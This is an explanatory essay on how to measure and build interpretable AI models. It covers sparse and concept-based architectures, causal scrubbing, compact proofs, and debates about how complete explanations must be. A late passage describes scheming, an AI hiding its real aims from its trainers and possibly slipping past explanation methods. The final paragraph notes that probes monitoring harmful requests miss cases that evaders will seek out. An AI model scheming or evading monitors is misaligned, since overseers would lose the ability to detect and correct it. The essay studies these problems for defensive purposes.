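Korznikov and colleagues also tested the network with each circuit removed. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons reproduced 96% of the probability of "mirror". But without those three, the network still gave "mirror" 90% of its usual probability, so the circuit must leave out other neurons that support the same answer. The researchers found their circuits by searching for small sets that work when everything else is set to zero, so the replication's criticism may apply here too.

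Korznikov and colleagues could use the network to test other methods because its parts are known. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the right number of features and the right number of active ones, then compared what they learned with the real neurons. Even in these ideal conditions, the autoencoder mostly failed to find them. Its output directions averaged 0.46 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction, and the transcoder's averaged 0.71.

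They also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 sparse ones. For example, one dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This result supports superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, and unlike the miniature networks of Elhage and colleagues, the dense layer represented features learned from real sentences. But like those networks, it couldn't save room by merging similar features.

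Sparse activity may be cheaper than sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of the network and fitted the loss with the formula

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ measures how wide the layers of neurons are and $K$ is the number of neurons active in each layer. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the rise. The researchers hope this points towards larger interpretable models. However, the formula comes from five-layer networks trained on stories for small children, which have little need of rare facts or long chains of reasoning.

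### Sparse attention in larger models

The largest attempt to build in sparsity, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), changed only the attention of existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. It trained them further with a penalty for each connection between one position in the text and another. The models kept less than 0.4% of these connections and still predicted their original training text about as well as before. The circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

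This suggests that most attention connections in ordinary models are dispensable, and the method takes much less compute than training a sparse model from scratch. But these edges are links between positions in a text, whereas Gao and colleagues' edges are single weights, so the two reductions aren't comparable. Making attention sparse also leaves billions of weights unexplained. For weights, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge.

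## Can interpretable-by-design models work on raw images and text?

Weight-sparse transformers are easier to read than ordinary models of similar ability, but they need far more computing power. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped design the apnea scorecard, argues that readable models often have no drawback, and calls it a myth that interpretability always reduces accuracy. She thinks that black boxes, models that are too complicated to understand or that their owners keep secret, should not make decisions that seriously affect people's lives. Her best evidence comes from data in tables, and it is less clear that her argument holds for images and text.

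### Three rules against 130 factors

American courts use COMPAS, a secret formula that takes more than 130 pieces of information, to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Its predictions affect decisions about bail and parole. Rudin and her collaborators searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules. The resulting model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

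The short model is also harder to use wrongly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a form with only age, sex and prior offences has a 3% chance.

Rudin reports a similar experience predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. The methods her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions. Rudin and colleagues therefore argue that interpretability often increases accuracy, but concede that making a model *sparse* almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, especially if the model is extremely small, like the apnea scorecard.

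Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and the larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is plausible for tabular data, where quite different methods often perform about the same. But a large set of accurate models doesn't have to include a simple one, and the most accurate models found so far for images are deep networks.

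Rudin isn't satisfied with a separate explanation of a black box, because an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, and adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements.

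### Who makes the terms?

Each column in a medical table already means something. A doctor has turned a series of blood pressure readings into "hypertension", and the scorecard only needs points for it. A 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph of a bird is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and no single number has a meaning like "hypertension". If the camera moves slightly, nearly all the numbers may change, though the photograph still shows the same bird.

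A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, though context can reverse it. "Hypertension" in a doctor's note is informative by itself, but "no history of hypertension" means the opposite. Rudin and colleagues count text as raw data, along with images and sound.

With raw data, the model has to produce the terms before it can combine them:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here $g$ turns the pixels or words $x$ into terms, and $f$ combines the terms into a prediction $\hat{y}$. In the apnea study, people produced the terms, so the model needed only a five-line $f$. For images, $g$ has to recognise things like beaks and bone spurs. Hinton thought there were no simple rules for this kind of task. Designers have mostly made $f$ readable and used a deep network for $g$.

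Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable networks of this kind suffice for raw data without losing accuracy, but that the definition of interpretability changes for such data. A model with a deep network for $g$ is at best partly interpretable, so the claim about raw data is weaker than the claim about tabular data, even if the accuracy is equally good.

### This looks like that

A birdwatcher might identify a sparrow by saying that its head looks like the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, built a network called ProtoPNet that makes comparisons of this kind:

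1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each position with 128 to 512 numbers.
2. The model has ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the description of a patch from a real training photograph, such as one particular sparrow's head.
3. For every prototype, the model finds the closest match in the new photograph and gives it a similarity score.
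4. A weighted sum of these scores gives each species its total.

If $d$ is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch, the score is

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototypical woodpecker's head, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototypical wing.

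Chen and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 species, cropped to show the bird. They built it on six image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network:

| Underlying network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
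| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the two weakest ordinary networks it was built on and less accurate than the other four, by up to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong ordinary network, but tripled the number of prototypes to 30 per species. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets together reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best competing model. When identifying 196 models of car, a single ProtoPNet came within three percentage points of the ordinary network.

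The readable part of the model is reasonably short. Ten comparisons explain a species' score, and a person could look through all 2,000 prototypes in under three hours at five seconds each. But the network that produces the descriptions still has millions of weights, and it determines what counts as similar.

"Looks like" may therefore overstate the resemblance. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, point out that a network can represent two images similarly even when they share nothing a person would recognise. However, Chen and colleagues checked the patches closest to each prototype and found that they generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. Prototypes whose closest patches showed different things usually came from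 the background, and the researchers could remove them automatically.

This is decent evidence that a prototype picks out a consistent part of the bird, but it doesn't establish whether the match depends on colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by explaining the prototypes after training. The reader is then back to relying on a separate explanation, which Rudin wanted to avoid.

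### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge's own design, called a BagNet, limits how much of the image the network can use at once. It is a modified version of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that processes small square patches separately. For each patch, the model calculates the evidence for every category, and then it takes the average:

$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot \phi(x_p)$$

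Here $\ell_c$ is the total evidence for category $c$, $P$ is the number of patches, $\phi(x_p)$ is the deep network's description of patch $x_p$, and $w_c$ holds the category's weights. Because this is a plain average, a patch's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the image, so a heat map can show exactly where the evidence came from.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the BagNet scored 87.6% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, and 80.5% with patches of 17 × 17. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's top five. VGG-16, an ordinary network from 2014, scored 90.1%, and the best older systems based on counting local features reached about 75%. The BagNet processed 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

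The heat maps explain some odd decisions. The BagNet often recognises a tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people like to photograph themselves holding their catch. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture also contained green cucumber, whose edges look like those of an apple. The model also ignores where things are, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

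Ordinary image networks also seem to work partly by adding up evidence from separate parts of an image. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures that people find hard to recognise, VGG-16 still scored 79.4%. Masking several distant parts of an image at once affected VGG-16 about as much as the effects of masking each part alone, added together. The match was weaker for deeper and more accurate networks, which combine distant parts of an image more.

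A BagNet's heat map shows that the network counts fingers as evidence for a tench, but not how it recognises fingers. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for the way the model combines evidence from different patches.

### Bone spurs in a bottleneck

Prototypes and patches have no names, so the reader has to work out what they represent. A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a deep network estimates concepts such as bone spurs from an X-ray, and a second step predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. The model's error was comparable to that of ordinary networks. If a doctor sees that the model has wrongly detected bone spurs, they can correct that concept and get a new prediction.

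The concepts can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a value between 0 and 1. To a reader, 0.90 and 0.99 both mean "yes", but the second step treats them differently. If the two steps train together, the network may learn to output 0.99 for older patients and 0.90 for younger ones. The prediction then depends on age, even though age is not one of the concepts.

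Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used post hoc methods, which explain a model after training, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Margeloiu particularly questions training both steps together, the option that Koh and colleagues favoured. The finding is worrying but not conclusive, because it relies on post hoc explanations, which Rudin considers unreliable.

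Koh and colleagues also tried training the second step on the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates. This removes the reward for encoding a patient's age in the value for bone spurs. The network might still detect bone spurs from the wrong part of the X-ray if something there usually appears alongside them.

True labels are expensive because experts have to provide them. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that this has limited the use of such models. They use labels from language models and account for each label's uncertainty. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports that for images, most designers now start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP can score how well a photograph fits a phrase such as "yellow wing stripe", so nobody has to label every photograph. But the score then comes from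 another large network that people can't interpret.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is roughly right for sorting images into known categories, where the readable designs match ordinary networks or fall a few points short. These designs have also exposed mistakes like the one about the tench. But they make only the last step readable. Most of the task is recognising features such as a beak or a bone spur, and a deep network still does that.

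### Words with fixed senses

Sorting text into categories is a similar problem. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds to a language model a layer in which each neuron learns one named concept, and applies this to collections of more than 500,000 texts. It also describes an earlier design in which GPT-4 labels the concepts in each text and a weighted sum of those labels predicts the category. The sum is easy to read, but the labels still come from GPT-4, one of the largest networks of its time.

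Writing text is harder, because the model has to choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step, on any subject. Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model for this in which each word has a fixed set of sense vectors, lists of numbers that make particular next words more or less likely. To continue a text, the model adds up the senses of all the words so far:

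$$o_i = \sum_{j} \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

$C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$, and $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ is the non-negative weight it gets at position $i$. The sum $o_i$ determines the probability of each possible next word. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applies the same formula to Chinese characters.

The model learns the senses without labels, and they specialise. For almost every word, sense 12 favours words on related subjects, while sense 3 favours words that often come directly after it. Sense 14 of a verb favours things that the verb typically acts on. Each sense pushes the prediction in the same direction in every sentence, and only the strength varies. This makes senses much more reliable than a neuron such as number 221 in BERT, whose apparent meaning changed from one collection of texts to another. A dictionary of the senses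 would have 800,000 entries, 16 for each of 50,000 words.

The dictionary alone wouldn't explain a prediction, because the weights depend on the whole text and an ordinary deep network calculates them. After "The film was not good, so we", for example, the senses of "good" are the same as in a favourable review. The formula can't subtract them, because the weights are never negative. The network has to give them less weight or draw more on other words, such as "not". A reader could look up what each sense contributes, but nobody can read the part of the model that responds to the negation. The sum would also be long, with 8,000 terms for a 500-word text if each word had 16 senses.

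### A language model with 133,000 concepts

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the start-up Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They used an automated system to tag millions of documents, then merged the tags into a list of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine" and "state elections". A smaller model then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts.

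Steerling-8B processes text with an ordinary transformer. Just before the output, it rewrites the final activations $h$ as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The first sum covers the labelled concepts, where $k_i$ measures how active concept $i$ is and $K_i$ is its vector. The second covers about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what neither sum captures. The output step only multiplies and adds, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score.

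This exactness doesn't show that the concepts matter, because the residual is defined as $h$ minus the two sums. The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept vectors were random. The same is true of the local replacement models behind attribution graphs. The concepts matter only if the model can work without the residual, which Madsen and colleagues encourage by dropping it at random during training. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual.

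According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts. That figure includes the 100,000 concepts that nobody named, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person can understand. The technical report calculates such shares from absolute values, which can also mislead. Suppose that the labelled concepts add 10 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 9.5, and the residual adds 0.5. The residual then supplies half of the total score of 1, but by this measure the concepts account for 97.5%. Removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard tests, which is better evidence of how much the concepts contribute.

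Leakage is a problem here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be calculated correctly, but its label would be incomplete. To discourage this, they replace the model's estimates with the true concept labels during training, always at first and less often later. They also found that subtracting the concept for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. They fixed this by suppressing only the tokens that the concept makes more likely. This gives better control of the output, but the concept's vector still has effects that its label doesn't describe.

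The sum also comes very late in the process. If Steerling-8B completed the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its concepts might include Texas or state capitals. They wouldn't show whether the model had worked out the state first or memorised the answer, because that would have happened earlier, in the transformer. The concept module contains only 4% of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

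Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the report, compares the model with open models of similar size on seven tests. Steerling-8B had much less training than most of them. Two of the tests are in mathematics, and leaving them out changes the ranking:

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
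|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling-8B beats two older models overall but comes last when the mathematics tests are excluded. Its training included a late phase with extra mathematics and code, which probably helped on those tests. The models differ so much in data and computing power that the table can't show how much the concepts lower Steerling-8B's scores.

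Guide Labs also trained models with and without the concept module, using amounts of compute that varied a thousandfold. The module made predictions slightly worse, and the gap did not grow as compute increased. These are the company's own results, but they are the best evidence that a language model can include a concept layer without predicting much worse.

The company also reports that its models become easier to understand as they grow, because larger ones detect concepts better and have concept vectors that fit their labels better. But all four of its measures concern the concept module, which Madsen and colleagues expect to shrink to less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models. The rest of the model, which nobody can interpret, would grow much faster than the module.

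Even the readable part has an L0 count of about 133,000 for each token, because every concept has an activation above zero, as Madsen and colleagues describe it. A list of the ten largest contributions may be a useful summary of one answer, but unlike the five lines of the apnea scorecard, it isn't the full calculation. Rudin's proposed ban wouldn't apply to language models for now, because nobody has built a fully readable one that writes equally well. Her milder proposal could apply to them in high-stakes uses, and it would require companies to report comparisons like the one with and without the concept module.

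## How much can an explanation leave out and still serve its purpose?

Like a list of Steerling-8B's ten largest contributions, any explanation of a large network that is short enough to read leaves something out, and a longer one can usually match the network more closely. If $|E|$ is the length of an explanation $E$, and $d(E, f)$ measures how far it departs from the network $f$, then the smallest error possible at length $L$ is

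$$\epsilon(L) = \min_{|E| \le L} d(E, f)$$

This error cannot rise as $L$ grows. How fast it falls depends on how researchers count length, how they measure error and which inputs they test, and their choices have varied widely.

### Swapping what shouldn't matter

The usual way to measure error is to remove the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out and see whether the network still works. The result depends on what replaces them. Zeros and averages can give the rest of the network values that it never normally receives. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random. This keeps the part's normal range of values but removes any information about the current input.

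Causal scrubbing also tests the parts that the explanation includes. Suppose a network reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third number doesn't matter. When the network reads (5, 6, 7), the researchers can then replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. They can't take B's activation from there, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't, but they can take it from (1, 9, 2). They make every kind of swap that the explanation permits, all at once, and calculate

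$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{swapped}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

Redwood Research tested an explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In the explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The explanation scored 88% with an added account of how the first two heads get their information, 84% with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both.

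The most detailed explanation got the lowest score because each added detail permits more swaps, and each swap can expose a mistake. An explanation in which everything matters permits no swaps, so it scores 100%. The score therefore means little without some measure of how specific the explanation is.

The method also cast doubt on researchers' understanding of the mechanism that continues "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier. In a two-layer model, the simple account of this mechanism recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding several more routes for the information, including one that compares three consecutive tokens instead of one.

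Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote of scores like 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." An explanation with a middling score might be basically wrong, or right except for many small factors. A high score isn't conclusive either. If one part of a network applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses it where it doesn't apply, an explanation can leave out the second part and still score well on inputs where the rule works. Swapping also can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, the same weakness that let pruned circuits produce "him" based on the wrong person.

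Geiger (2025) brings causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders under one mathematical theory, causal abstraction, in which faithfulness is a matter of degree. This makes the methods easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how faithful an explanation needs to be.

### Familiar brackets and unfamiliar ones

An explanation can also be accurate on one set of inputs but fail on another. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model has to choose the right closing bracket. Its first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and its second uses this to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

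Friedman and colleagues then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the directions along which those numbers varied most over 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who relied on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles such patterns.

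The few directions the simplification keeps seem to capture coarse properties, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which may be enough for familiar strings. It drops finer distinctions because they account for less of the variation in the training strings, but the network needs them for unfamiliar strings.

A different simplification, which gave all the attention to whichever position already had the most, caused the opposite mistake. The simplified model matched the original well except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. Someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

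The researchers found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. These models were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the gap in a commercial model is unknown.

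Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. Explanatory faithfulness is the better standard, but they define it relative to a set of inputs too. In the bracket experiment, the simplified attention patterns also matched the real ones more closely on familiar strings than on unfamiliar ones, so checking the steps on familiar strings alone would not have revealed the problem.

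### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out. A good explanation should make the proof shorter without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much.

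Researchers trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with one attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is simple. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. For example, if the list contains 40 and 43, 43 gets about 40 times as much attention, so the model outputs 43.

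The longest proof uses no explanation and runs the model on all $64^4$ lists, about 16.8 million. A shorter one relies on the way the head averages over the list. If no single wrong number can make the model err, even when repeated, then no mixture of wrong numbers can either, so the proof only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, which lets them handle many small numbers together.

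| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of small variations | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and guarantees less than five percentage points less. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second and guarantees a further 25 points less. The last two proofs are about equally long, but the better one uses the fact that some quantities hardly vary. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length tended to guarantee more for models that matched the explanation more closely.

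The proof doesn't change how accurate the models are, but the accuracy it can guarantee falls because it has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. A hundred errors of size 0.01 in random directions typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that ignores their directions has to allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix used to compute attention separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless.

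*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a joint test of accuracy and simplicity, which can be applied to explanations from any source. Gross and colleagues repeated the experiment on 604 models with lists of other lengths, but they left larger networks, and networks with neurons, to future work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded them, doubts that compact proofs will ever work for large networks. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it requires showing that countless incidental interactions don't combine harmfully. Proving that something has no structure is notoriously difficult, and nobody has even proved that the ten digits appear equally often in pi.

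### Charging for surprises

Hilton instead proposes assuming that the omitted parts have no relevant structure until someone points some out. This produces a heuristic explanation, which is a best estimate that later discoveries can overturn. For the transformers that find the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the real accuracy than the guarantees were.

To compare such explanations, Hilton proposes surprise accounting, which charges for everything in bits:

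$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

This is close to the two-part code, which adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Hilton's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. If each output were a coin toss, that would be 256 bits of surprise.

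The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Recording this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and it reduces the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to 0.415. If we also notice that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, we know that one of the OR's inputs is always TRUE. The output is therefore always TRUE, and the surprise falls to zero.

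| What the explanation covers | Its own cost | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The last gate and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| The last gate and the pattern of all gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row shows why a partial explanation can be hard to judge. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and barely lowers the total, but it is an essential part of the final answer.

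The 23-bit explanation also leaves out what the top half of the circuit computes. Hilton built that half with 21 random choices, and none of them affects the result. So an explanation can omit most of a system and still fully answer one question. Someone who wanted to know what the top half outputs for a particular input would need those 21 bits.

By the same accounting, a plain table of answers is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. Applying this to a language model is still a plan. ARC wants computers to search for the explanations. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC's current goal is to predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as one can by running the network on a sample of inputs.

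### The smallest circuit, or one of many

With any of these measures, finding the shortest adequate explanation may be impractical. A network with 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ possible subsets of neurons, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Some methods can sometimes avoid testing every subset, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the search are NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Many versions are also hard to solve approximately, and limiting the network to a few layers doesn't make them easier.

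Some less ambitious searches are feasible, and trained networks may be easier to search than the worst case. Still, a researcher who finds a circuit with 12 nodes usually can't rule out a smaller one with eight.

A network may also contain many equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was so small that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 of them gave perfect answers.

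Méloux and colleagues then considered two procedures the network might be following. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. These give the same answers by different steps. The researchers looked for neurons that could stand for each step, then changed those neurons' values and compared the network's output with what the procedure would give. Both procedures passed perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways in all to match their steps to neurons.

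This is awkward for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network has one ideal explanation. Such an explanation may exist, but these tests couldn't identify it. Larger models can have the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having more than one explanation may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the network. Any of the 85 circuits would be enough to predict this network's answers, but some might not predict what happens after further training or damage to some of the neurons.

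### The cases that drop out

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most practical objection to short explanations is that such explanations leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks arise. In AI Frontiers, they argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people who look for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

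Most of the measures above make this problem worse, because they average over many inputs. An account that is right about 99.9% of a model's answers is wrong about 1,000 in every million. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that these errors are concentrated in unfamiliar cases, which get almost no weight in a test on typical data. If the errors were instead spread randomly across the answers, most would probably be harmless.

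A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes the particularly difficult case of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people who train it. Scheming may not affect how well the model performs, so a search that rewards explaining performance may leave it out. The search would somehow have to explain scheming without also explaining everything else that doesn't affect performance.

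However, a short explanation doesn't always lose the edge cases. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer was far from complete, yet the researchers could use it to predict unusual mistakes because it described the model's method, which fails in foreseeable places. A summary of what a model usually does doesn't show where its method will fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is therefore stronger against summaries of behaviour than against short, accurate descriptions of a mechanism.

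Representation engineering, the approach they prefer, has the same weakness. Researchers using it look for broad properties, such as honesty, in patterns across many neurons. Those patterns are also compressed descriptions, so they need the same tests on unusual inputs.

### Useful or complete?

In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic view, in which partial understanding is enough if it proves useful on real tasks. Shlegeris had reached a similar conclusion after working on causal scrubbing. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy ones, and he even wishes his team had never tried. He recommends testing methods that use a model's internals by seeing what people can do with those methods. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had given more encouraging results on tiny models, where the explanation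 of clock arithmetic held up well under the test.

The pragmatic standard can be hard to meet. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer*, collected cases of unexpected behaviour by language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that could only read the transcript. The tools may still have given true information about the model, but it didn't help the agents predict the results.

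The standard also has a gap, because people can only test a method on tasks they have thought of. A tool that works on today's tasks may fail on a new kind of input, as the simplified bracket models did. This is one reason to want what Leo Gao defends, the more ambitious aim of understanding a network completely, starting with one of moderate size. With a complete account, people could look for failures they hadn't anticipated.

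So far, though, the explanations closest to complete are of tiny networks that perform a single task. For the models people use, the pragmatic view fits the evidence better. But it can't replace complete understanding when someone needs to know that a failure will never happen, so the choice between them depends on the purpose.

### Debugging, monitoring and guarantees

An explanation can leave out the most when it is used for debugging. An engineer who wants to know why the BagNet mistook a cleaver for an apple only needs to learn that the cucumber in the picture caused the mistake, and can ignore everything else the network does. The engineer can check this explanation by removing the cucumber and running the network again. If there were several causes, finding one is still progress. A repair needs wider testing, because a change that corrects one answer may make others wrong.

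An explanation used for monitoring can leave out the mechanism, but it has to cover rare cases. The most important measure of a linear probe for harmful requests is how many it misses. A probe that catches 99% of 10,000 harmful requests still misses 100, and people who want to get past it will look for more like those. Developers therefore can't rely only on its score on familiar requests and have to keep testing it on new kinds.

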